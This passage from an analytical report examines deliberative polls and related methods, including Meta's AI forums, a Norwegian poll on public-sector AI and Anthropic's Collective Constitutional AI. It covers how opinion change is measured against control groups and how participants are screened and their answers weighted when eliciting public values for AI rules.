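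Participants learned about the subject. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Their general knowledge of British politics did not improve.

People who knew more at the end had also changed their opinions more. On four of the five subjects that Luskin and colleagues analysed, someone who answered all seven factual questions correctly moved further than someone who answered none, by about 7% to 10% of the scale. The researchers interpret this as a sign that learning drove the changes. They may be right, but they measured what people knew at the end, not how much they had learned. They did so because someone who started with nearly full marks had little room to improve. Knowledgeable people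 may instead have listened more closely or been more willing to reconsider.

### America in One Room, 2019

America in One Room, a later event, had the control group that Manchester lacked. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The 844 people in the control group answered the same questions as the participants at about the same times.

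The voters rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, focus on the 26 that divided the parties most. On each of these, at least 15% of Republicans started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats at the other, and in each party most of those who took a position were on their party's side.

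| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Republicans, before | Republicans, after | Democrats, before | Democrats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
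| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

On immigration, most of the change in opinion was among Republicans. The share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. On the economy, mainly Democrats changed their views, and their support for the newborn bond fell from 62% to 21%. Some came to worry about the national debt, or about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different living costs.

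The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant, including one where the gap hardly narrowed but both parties ended up on the same side. The control group changed very little. Among participants, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans also warmed by 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14.

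The gap between the parties sometimes narrowed even though both moved in the same direction. Both turned against the newborn bond, for example, but Democrats had started out more supportive and their support fell further. Participants who began at the very ends of the scale became less extreme on average on all 26 proposals. Random answering would produce the same pattern, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down. But control group members who began at the ends had just as much room to drift, and participants moved significantly more than those members did on all 26 proposals.

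Overall, opinion moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. The event as a whole is therefore unlikely to have favoured one party, though the material on any one subject could have. The sample included no undocumented immigrants, since they cannot register to vote, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their experiences into the discussion.

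### Whether the new opinions last

Most of the changes had faded by the following summer. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single left-right score. Ten months after Dallas, the participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they began, and the weekend's effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group.

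Participants in a deliberative poll give their considered judgement while the arguments are fresh, then go home to their usual friends and news sources and forget some of what they heard. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this forgetting does not matter much if the poll is meant to advise whoever makes the decision. A jury's verdict keeps its value even if the jurors later forget the evidence. A developer that revises its rules every few months could reasonably take the same view and hold another poll when the issue comes up again.

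The participants' voting intentions did still differ from the control group's after a year. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the weekend made people more engaged with politics, and that engaged people were more likely to vote in line with their policy views. But that would be a very large effect for one weekend, especially since the changes in policy opinion had mostly faded. Some of the gap may have existed from the start, as the 2021 study's breakdown of participants by party covers 178 Democrats and only 120 Republicans. Weighting the answers may have corrected some or all of that imbalance.

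### Information or discussion

If the briefing caused most of the change in people's opinions, a developer could send them a booklet instead of paying for a hotel. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, tested this with residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns, who considered whether to expand the local airport and whether the towns should share revenue. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, that 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part.

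Half of the participants discussed revenue-sharing before the airport, and the other half did the reverse. Midway through, each half had deliberated on only one issue, though everyone had received the same invitation and briefing. Comparing the two halves at that point shows what the formal sessions added.

The sessions produced most of the change in opinion on revenue-sharing but had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport. J-PAL suggests that residents had already heard and argued a good deal about the airport, whereas revenue-sharing was less familiar. Most questions about AI systems are probably closer to revenue-sharing, since few people have debated topics such as what a chatbot should remember.

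Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment, together with one by Sandefur and others in Tanzania, as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all. The New Haven results support this claim better for revenue-sharing than for the airport. They also don't fully separate information from discussion, since a formal session in a deliberative poll normally includes questions to experts, whose answers may teach people new facts. A safer conclusion is that a booklet alone often changes opinions less than a booklet followed by an organised event.

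### Whether discussion distorts opinion

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned of a "law of group polarization": a group that leans one way before a discussion will usually lean further that way afterwards. Suppose six people who mildly oppose a rule discuss it. They will mostly hear arguments against it, because those are the ones the group knows. Each of them may also want to seem at least as firmly opposed as the others.

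Luskin and colleagues looked for this among the twenty small groups in Manchester. They combined the survey questions into five subjects, which gave them 100 cases, one for each group on each subject. If Sunstein's law held, groups that started out tougher or softer on crime than the average participant should usually have moved further in the same direction. That happened in 51 of the 100 cases, about what chance would produce.

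Members' opinions became more alike in 53 of the 100 cases and less alike in the others, so there was no general trend toward conformity either. The results varied a good deal by topic. On the role of families and schools in preventing crime, opinions converged in 17 of the 20 groups, while on punishment they spread out in 15. A person's group had a small influence. Moving someone from the group with the lowest starting average to the one with the highest would have shifted their opinion by about 4% of the scale.

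Another worry is that men and educated people will talk the others into agreeing with them. If that had happened in Manchester, women and people with less education should have changed their minds more, and neither group did. This does not prove that everyone had an equal say, because confident speakers may still have chosen what their groups talked about, and surveys before and after the event would not detect that.

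Later research with more data supports these results. *Deliberative Distortions?* pools 21 deliberative polls and finds no strong or regular tendency for groups to converge, become more extreme, or move towards the opinions of their more advantaged members. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) analysed a separate large experiment in which organisers randomly assigned people to discussion groups. They developed a method to distinguish persuasion from measurement error, and their results did not fit Sunstein's law.

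Sunstein may still be right about ordinary conversation. Fishkin and colleagues point out that a deliberative poll is designed to remove the causes he identified. The groups are mixed, the moderator brings up both sides' arguments, and nobody has to reveal a final opinion to the others. A developer that invited its keenest users to discuss a rule in an open forum would have none of these protections.

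### Discussion with an AI moderator

Because flying hundreds of people to a hotel is expensive, Fishkin's group at Stanford University has built an online platform that runs video discussions without a human moderator. It puts people into groups of about ten and gives each speaker 45 seconds at a time. It also prompts people who have been silent, intervenes when someone is abusive and takes the group through the arguments for and against each proposal. The participants themselves vote on whether they have covered a proposal well enough to move on.

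In 2021 the platform hosted a second America in One Room, on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 groups and a control group of 661. Average opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, support among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more, and Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear power plants. Participants moved significantly more than the control group on 22 of the 27 questions that divided the parties most.

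Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other polls had rated human moderators. Online deliberation can clearly change opinions, in a pattern much like the one in Dallas. It is harder to say whether it does so as well as meeting in person, because the two American events covered different subjects in different years. A proper test would randomly assign people to one format or the other.

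AI moderation may also put some people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as checking facts or summarising arguments, and told them at random that either an AI system or a person would do each one. People were less interested in taking part when the AI system did the work, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. The difference was greater among people who thought AI was risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it. They were judging only descriptions, so experience might change their minds. Still, this is a particular problem for value elicitation, because if people who distrust AI stay away from an AI-moderated poll about AI, the sample will be biased on the subject of the poll.

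Researchers at Google DeepMind have used AI in a different role, to draft statements that a whole group might accept. In their system, the Habermas Machine, people write their opinions and a language model drafts statements based on them. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that does best overall. The participants then criticise it, and the system revises it. People endorsed these statements more than ones written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the system is built to find common ground among people's existing opinions and does not brief them on the subject, so it cannot replace the teaching part of a deliberative poll.

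### Whether a taught sample can speak for everyone else

When a deliberative poll changes people's minds, their views no longer match those of the public they came from. By the end of the weekend in Dallas, 40% of the Republicans there wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return. Among Republicans who had not attended, the figure was presumably still close to 79%.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects to giving such results authority over everyone else. Citizens who did not take part would have to obey conclusions they do not share and have had no chance to examine. She calls this "blind deference". Telling them that the participants were people like them does not help, because the participants did not all agree in the end. A Republican at home who favours sending undocumented immigrants back cannot know whether the weekend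 would have changed his mind or left him among the 40%. Someone whose chatbot refuses a request because of what a panel concluded after a weekend of study is in a similar position.

Fishkin mainly replies that the result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions, and that people outside the room count because the organisers drew the sample from everyone. This explains whose opinion the poll tries to estimate, but it gives someone who disagrees little reason to comply. Another problem is that the participants' opinions had mostly faded ten months after Dallas. By then, a policy based on the poll might have had no more support among the people who recommended it than among anyone else.

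Another reply is to publish the participants' reasons so that outsiders can judge them. Oregon has done this since 2010 with its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which 20 to 24 voters study a ballot proposal for four or five days and write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments on such reviews in five states, with 10,872 respondents. Some voters read the statement, while others read nothing or only the official guide. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the proposal were true.

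Reading the statement made people's answers more accurate. The gain was about the same regardless of sex, age, education or interest in politics, but it was slightly smaller for Asian, Black and Hispanic voters than for white voters. Among white voters, the share of confident correct answers was about 10 points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with 7 points among Hispanic voters. Ársælsson and Gastil could not explain the difference with their data. They suspect that some minority voters doubt whether the panel took account of people like them, because a panel of that size in Oregon would include only one or two members of any minority group.

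These experiments measured what readers knew, which is only part of what Fishkin needs. People who did not take part may understand the facts better and still reject the participants' conclusion. Muradova and Suiter (2022), in *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic*, review research on how the wider public reacts to mini-publics and report mixed results. In one study, learning about a mini-public moved people's opinions towards those of its members, but in another this held only partly for two policies, on the retirement age and payroll taxes. Dutch experiments found that people were more willing to accept a contentious decision if a mini-public had been involved, even when the decision went against them.

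Muradova and Suiter's own experiment was less encouraging. In April 2020 they showed 2,088 people in the United States and Britain a news story about extending a COVID-19 lockdown. In different versions, the decision followed a mini-public, a public consultation, a debate among politicians or no process at all. Mentioning a mini-public did not make people more willing to comply, and it could make those who distrusted mini-publics less willing. The researchers had thought this might happen, because in an emergency people may want a quick, centralised decision. People may well react differently to a less urgent question.

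Even consistently favourable results would not satisfy Lafont, because she objects to people deferring to a panel they trust without looking at its reasons. Fishkin's most ambitious reply is therefore to let far more people deliberate for themselves, and his group built the online platform partly for this purpose. Until that happens, Lafont would treat a mini-public's conclusions as one consideration among many in a public debate that everyone can join.

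## What changed when people deliberated about AI

Fishkin and his colleagues have run deliberative polls about AI since 2022, several of them with Meta. The largest, in October 2023, consisted of separate polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in control groups. Participants spent a weekend online discussing how chatbots should treat their users. On most of the proposals, their opinions did not change significantly more than the control groups' did.

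### Who took part in Meta's forum

YouGov recruited people from its online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. A third of the people it interviewed said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited most of them and kept the rest as controls.

| Stage of recruitment | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 16,344 |
| Said they were interested | 5,476 |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 |
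| Took part | 1,545 |
| Interested, but kept as controls | 1,502 |
| Controls who answered the second survey | 1,108 |

About 9% of the people interviewed took part. If the organisers had invited everyone who was interested, and the same share of invitees had come, about 13% would have taken part.

Choosing controls who were also interested in attending was sensible, because people who want to spend a weekend talking about chatbots probably differ from people who don't. But only 39% of those invited came, while 74% of the controls answered the second survey. The participants had all found time for a whole weekend, which many of the controls would not have done. Chang and colleagues cannot fully correct for this, because the organisers did not send the second survey to invited people who stayed away.

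In the United States, 68% of participants had at least some tertiary education. A later comparison in the same analysis gives 62%, the same as among the controls, probably because it uses weighted answers. Weighting seems to have mattered more in Brazil, where people with no more than primary education made up 8% of participants but 22% in the later comparison. Their answers would then have counted nearly three times as much as they would have without weighting.

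YouGov's weights corrected for age, sex and education, and for race in the United States, but not for experience with AI. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out, around 60% of participants in each country had already used it or a similar chatbot, which was probably well above the national share. This matters because American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to favour letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Chang and colleagues call the samples highly representative, but that claim is more convincing for age and sex than for familiarity with AI.

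### Subtracting the control group's change

Chang and colleagues estimate the effect of the forum by subtracting the controls' change in average rating from the participants', a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should get their information mainly from the user's national organisations. People rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). German participants gave it an average of 5.32 before the weekend and 5.80 afterwards, a rise of 0.48. The German control group's average fell by 0.53, from 6.02 to 5.49. The estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, 1.01 points, which is the second largest in the forum.

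More than half of that effect comes from a fall in the average among people who did not attend. If German opinion was turning against national organisations that month, the forum reversed the trend among participants, and the full point is its effect. But the control group's first average may have been unusually high by chance. Such an average tends to fall in the next survey because people's answers vary, and the calculation would count that fall as an effect of the forum.

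This is mainly a problem for the German results. Before the weekend, the German participants and controls gave significantly different ratings to 13 of the 36 proposals in the comparison, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two in each country. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on proposals where the groups had already differed. The gap between the groups narrowed in three of those five cases and reversed in the other two. Random wavering in people's answers would produce much the same pattern.

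One result from Spain is easier to trust because nearly all of the estimated effect comes from change among the participants. Participants and controls were asked whether chatbots should use a person's emotional cues to guide a conversation if the person knows about it. The participants' score rose by 0.70, from 5.86, and the controls' by 0.09, from 5.93, for an estimated effect of 0.61.

### Which opinions moved

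With 36 proposals and four countries, there are 144 such comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about seven. Ten of those were also significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but several of the weaker results are probably due to chance, and there is no way to tell which. Spain had 11 of the significant effects, Germany eight, Brazil seven and the United States four. Fourteen proposals showed no significant effect in any country, and no proposal showed one in all four.

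The American figures show how much the control group matters. Compared only with their own earlier answers, participants' ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals. When the controls' changes were subtracted, only four of the proposals still showed a significant change. For example, support for keeping an entertainment chatbot within its role rose by 0.58 points among participants, but it also rose by 0.30 among the controls, who did not attend the forum. Subtraction also adds the control group's random variation to the participants', which makes real effects harder to detect. With about 240 American controls, an effect usually had to reach about half a point to count as significant, so the analysis may have missed smaller effects.

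The most consistent changes concerned personal data. Relative to the controls, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States and 0.49 in Spain. Germany's fall of 0.46 was not significant. In the same three countries, support rose for using conversations if people know about it and can delete their history. Support for each of the other proposals changed significantly in at most two countries.

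Deliberation had two other effects in the American sample. Participants became more supportive of chatbots that cite only peer-reviewed science or discussions in major news outlets, while the control group became slightly less supportive. Participants also wanted fewer reminders that they were talking to a machine. The share who wanted one with every response fell from 34% to 19%, and more people came to prefer an occasional reminder or a single one at registration.

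Opinions about romantic chatbots barely changed outside Germany. About 37% of Americans favoured letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, both before and after the weekend. In every country, more than 70% of participants wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship by the end. German participants became more accepting of romance by 0.60 points relative to the controls, but they had started 1.1 points below the controls, the widest starting gap in the forum.

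Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments. That seems right, and it gives a developer more reason to trust those answers. But because opinions on romance barely changed, an ordinary survey of the same people would have given almost the same result on that topic for much less money.

Deliberation moved some opinions in opposite directions in different countries. One proposal was that chatbots should present the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local or national ones. Relative to the controls, support fell by 0.55 points in Brazil and rose by 0.49 in Spain. The Brazilian participants had started much more favourable, so deliberation brought the two countries closer together. Support went from 7.49 to 6.77 in Brazil and from 5.97 to 6.28 in Spain.

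Brazil and Germany also disagreed about letting people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person, but much less than the estimated effects suggest. The effect was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany, yet German participants' average support fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04. The German effect is positive because the control group's average fell further, from 3.88 to 3.31. A developer that saw only the estimated effects could easily and wrongly conclude that informed Germans are more relaxed about this kind of deception.

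### AI agents in six countries

Meta's October 2024 forum was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The organisers ran separate polls in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, and Chang and colleagues report 1,033 in the control groups.

Participants considered 19 proposals. They preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They wanted agents to report what they had done and to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the centre that houses Fishkin's group, adds that participants were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making clear what they are doing.

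Some of their general beliefs changed too. Fewer participants agreed afterwards that proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents help people be creative. Fewer thought that AI would make people feel less lonely, whereas agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in all four countries in 2023. The countries, the technology and the briefing were all different, so it is hard to say why the loneliness results differed.

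Meta interprets the results as broad support for personalised AI, provided that users have transparency and control. Stanford's summary presents those conditions before the support. Both describe the same answers fairly, but a product team might build quite different things depending on which it read.

In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for a forum on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky tasks if an agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before the final step.

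Participants also preferred agents adapted to their culture over standard ones, but wanted agents to ask about their norms rather than guess them from their language or location. The published summaries report participants' views after deliberation, but not how much those views had changed or whether the control group's views had changed too. They are therefore better evidence of what informed people want than of how deliberation changed their views. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announces another round for 2026, with more companies.

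### AI glasses, and forums on law and local government

Meta held another forum in November 2025, on glasses that use AI to record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports detailed results for the 319 American participants. They received the usual briefing and could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, which 57% did.

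| US participants, November 2025 | In favour, before | In favour, after | Against, before | Against, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Governments decide how people use glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% |
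| People decide for themselves in public, following social norms | 59.2% | 67.9% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| No rules for using glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |

Opposition to glasses that record automatically grew by 18 points, but support fell by only about 2. In net terms, nearly all of the new opposition came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. Deliberation in this case mostly helped people form an opinion, not reverse one. Participants saw a case for automatic recording in an emergency or to help disabled wearers, but some worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be filmed.

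The answers about public places don't imply an obvious policy. Most participants rejected having no rules, but most also wanted people to decide for themselves, and fewer than two in five wanted governments to decide. They may have considered social norms a kind of rule. A developer would have to ask them, because the averages alone don't show what they meant.

The American participants' average ratings changed significantly on 12 of 27 proposals about how glasses should record and who should decide on their use. These changes are measured only against the participants' own earlier answers. In 2023, three-quarters of the significant American changes disappeared once Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's changes, so some of these 12 would probably disappear under the same test. The largest seem more likely to remain. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide rose by 1.30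 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and support for having no rules in public fell by 1.04, while no rating among the American controls in 2023 changed by more than about 0.6.

Other organisers have asked about laws and public institutions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law that regulates algorithms used to make decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. With only 52 participants, the Colorado percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the poll can detect only large differences between Colorado and the rest of the country.

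In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. This civic assembly gave the county recommendations it could act on directly, but they do not show how anyone's private opinion changed.

A cheaper method is to include the briefing in an ordinary survey, as the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did in a 2025 survey on AI. Respondents read background information and arguments for and against before answering, but did not meet one another or question experts. If the New Haven experiment is a guide, a briefing alone may change fewer minds than a briefing followed by discussion, especially on unfamiliar subjects. A survey like this also needs a comparison group that answers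 without the briefing. Otherwise, researchers can measure informed opinion but not how the briefing affected it.

### Public services in Norway

The clearest evidence that deliberation can make people more favourable to AI comes from Norway. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) describe a deliberative poll on whether the government should use AI in deciding where to settle refugees, whom to release on parole, and which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work.

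The researchers randomly sampled 24,001 people and recruited 207 of them, fewer than 1%. Of these, 118 deliberated at one of two events in June and September 2022, and the other 89 served as controls. Everyone rated each use of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (support very strongly). The averages below come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

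| Average support for using AI, 1 to 7 | Participants, before | Participants, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Granting parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The control group's views hardly changed. In the researchers' models, taking part shifted views by between 0.85 and 1.0 points for each use, which is a large change for one day. On parole, participants went from leaning slightly against AI to leaning slightly in favour, though they remained more doubtful about it than about the other two uses. Their greater caution is reasonable, because mistakes about parole can keep someone in prison or put others in danger.

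The sample's main weakness is that participants were more educated than the full sample. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample. They were also more likely to have voted in the last national election. Weighting the results by age, sex and county gave almost the same effects, but those weights do not correct for education. If people without degrees react differently to a day of expert presentations, the study could have missed it.

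The participants also said they knew more about AI and about how the government made these decisions, while the controls reported no such gain. Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental support for earlier surveys in which people who knew more about AI were more favourable to it. Their experiment shows that the event as a whole raised support, but not that knowledge was the reason, because participants also talked to each other, read a briefing and heard experts. Participants rated their own knowledge, and after a day on the subject they may have felt better informed than they were. Both events took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few Norwegians had used a chatbot like it, so a poll today would start from different opinions.

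### Whether learning makes people favour AI

Participants in Meta's forums also tended to become more positive about AI. The organisers asked whether AI had a positive impact on people's everyday lives, their work and their personal lives, and combined the answers into one measure.

| Share who saw positive impacts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
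| Spain, 2023 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The share rose in all ten polls, though hardly at all in South Africa. These figures are not adjusted for changes among the controls. Part of the rise could also come from people who had no view before, since a fall in "do not know" answers can increase both the positive and negative shares. Some participants may also have warmed to AI because they had tried it and found it useful, regardless of what they thought of the arguments. In 2023, the share of Americans in the forum who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the surveys.

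Public mood affected participants' views of AI more than the weekend of deliberation did. American participants in 2025 were less positive after deliberating than those in 2023 had been beforehand. Raw opinion in the United States has stayed wary since. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls asked different questions from Meta's, and a person can find AI useful in daily life and still want companies to develop it more slowly.

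People can think better of AI overall and still reject particular uses of it. The Americans who became more positive about AI in November 2025 also turned against glasses that record without a command. In 2023, American participants learned more reasons for and against chatbots, and became more likely to agree both that chatbots help people to be creative (55% to 60%) and that they reproduce biases in their training data (57% to 69%). For a developer writing rules, these judgements about particular uses are more helpful than a general measure of enthusiasm.

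Other research seems to point the opposite way. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel find that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. They attribute this to a feeling that AI is magical. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a poem is more likely to be awed by it than someone who does, and the awe makes the program attractive.

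People who know less about AI can be keener on it even if deliberation raises support. Suppose Dana knows little about AI and rates an AI service 6 out of 10, while Erik knows a lot and rates it 4. Both go to a forum, and their ratings rise to 7 and 5. Taking part increased support in both of them, but Dana was keener than Erik both before and after. Tully and her co-authors mainly compared different people, who may differ in much more than knowledge, whereas deliberative polls follow the same people over time.

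The two kinds of study also deal with different knowledge. AI literacy includes an understanding of how the technology works, which would dispel a sense of magic. The Norwegian participants learned about particular public services and how AI might fit into them. Participants in the forum on AI glasses got better at defining terms, but the Stanford lab found much less improvement in their understanding of how AI systems work. If they were drawn to AI partly by awe, they probably still felt most of it after the weekend.

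People were also asked to support different uses of AI, such as having a chatbot write them a poem or having the state use an algorithm when it settles refugees. Not knowing how a chatbot works may be part of its appeal. But people may fear a government system they cannot picture, and a concrete account of what it would do and who could overrule it may reassure them.

Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning people to either a lesson on how language models work or a briefing on one proposed use of AI and its safeguards. If the explanation is right, the lesson should reduce enthusiasm among people who had found AI magical, and the briefing should increase support among people who had feared that use. Even if both were accurate, whoever chose between them would have some influence over what the informed public appeared to want.

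## Screening and weighting the people who answer

A developer can also ask only people who already follow the subject, rather than teaching participants about it first. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to draw up a constitution from the views of ordinary Americans.

### Two questions at the door

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample that matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. Before inviting anyone, they asked two screening questions. The first asked which topics the person had discussed with friends or family in the past month: the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, or none of these. The second asked what kinds of news articles the person had read in the past four months, from a list that included generative AI, food, music and social media.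 Only people who picked AI both times could take part.

Respondents couldn't tell from either question which answer would qualify them, so the screen was hard to cheat. But it tested interest in AI more than understanding of it. Someone who had read one alarming article about AI and mentioned it to her brother would pass, while a retired programmer who avoids the news would not.

Huang and colleagues added the screen because they got more spam in pilots without it, and their other attempts to educate participants about AI had not solved this. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weak support, because having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than having recently read about AI and talked about it. The share of Americans who could pass was probably well below 58%. Matching the sample on age and income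 doesn't fix this. It gets the right number of older people, but they are all older people who talk about AI. The researchers did not collect statements from the people they turned away, so nobody knows how large the bias was.

The screen may also have worked for a reason that has little to do with AI. A careless respondent who ticks one answer at random in each list has a 1 in 30 chance of passing. Some of the improvement over the pilots may therefore have come from keeping out people who weren't paying attention to the survey, and an ordinary attention check could have done that without excluding anyone for being unfamiliar with AI. (OpenAI's 2025 survey required only that people could read English.)

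### From votes to a trained model

The 1,002 people who took part contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could write one. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

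To choose among these, Huang and colleagues did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other, and each statement got a score:

score = (share of group A expected to agree) × (share of group B expected to agree)

Suppose two-thirds of participants are in group A and all of them like a statement, while only 40% of group B do. Overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.40. The score weights participants, though not by knowledge. A member of the smaller group usually affects it more than a member of the larger one, which protects the smaller group from being outvoted.

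The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

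They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one emphasised impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more, and more of its principles promoted good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language, and paid raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, whereas the other model declined to answer. But the public model seems to have refused questions about political opinions more often, which fits its constitution's emphasis on impartiality.

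Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. The comparison also can't show what the screening did, since that would require comparing both models with a third, trained on statements from people who had failed the two questions. The researchers recommend more education and more time for deliberation for communities with little experience of AI.

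### How companies choose paid raters

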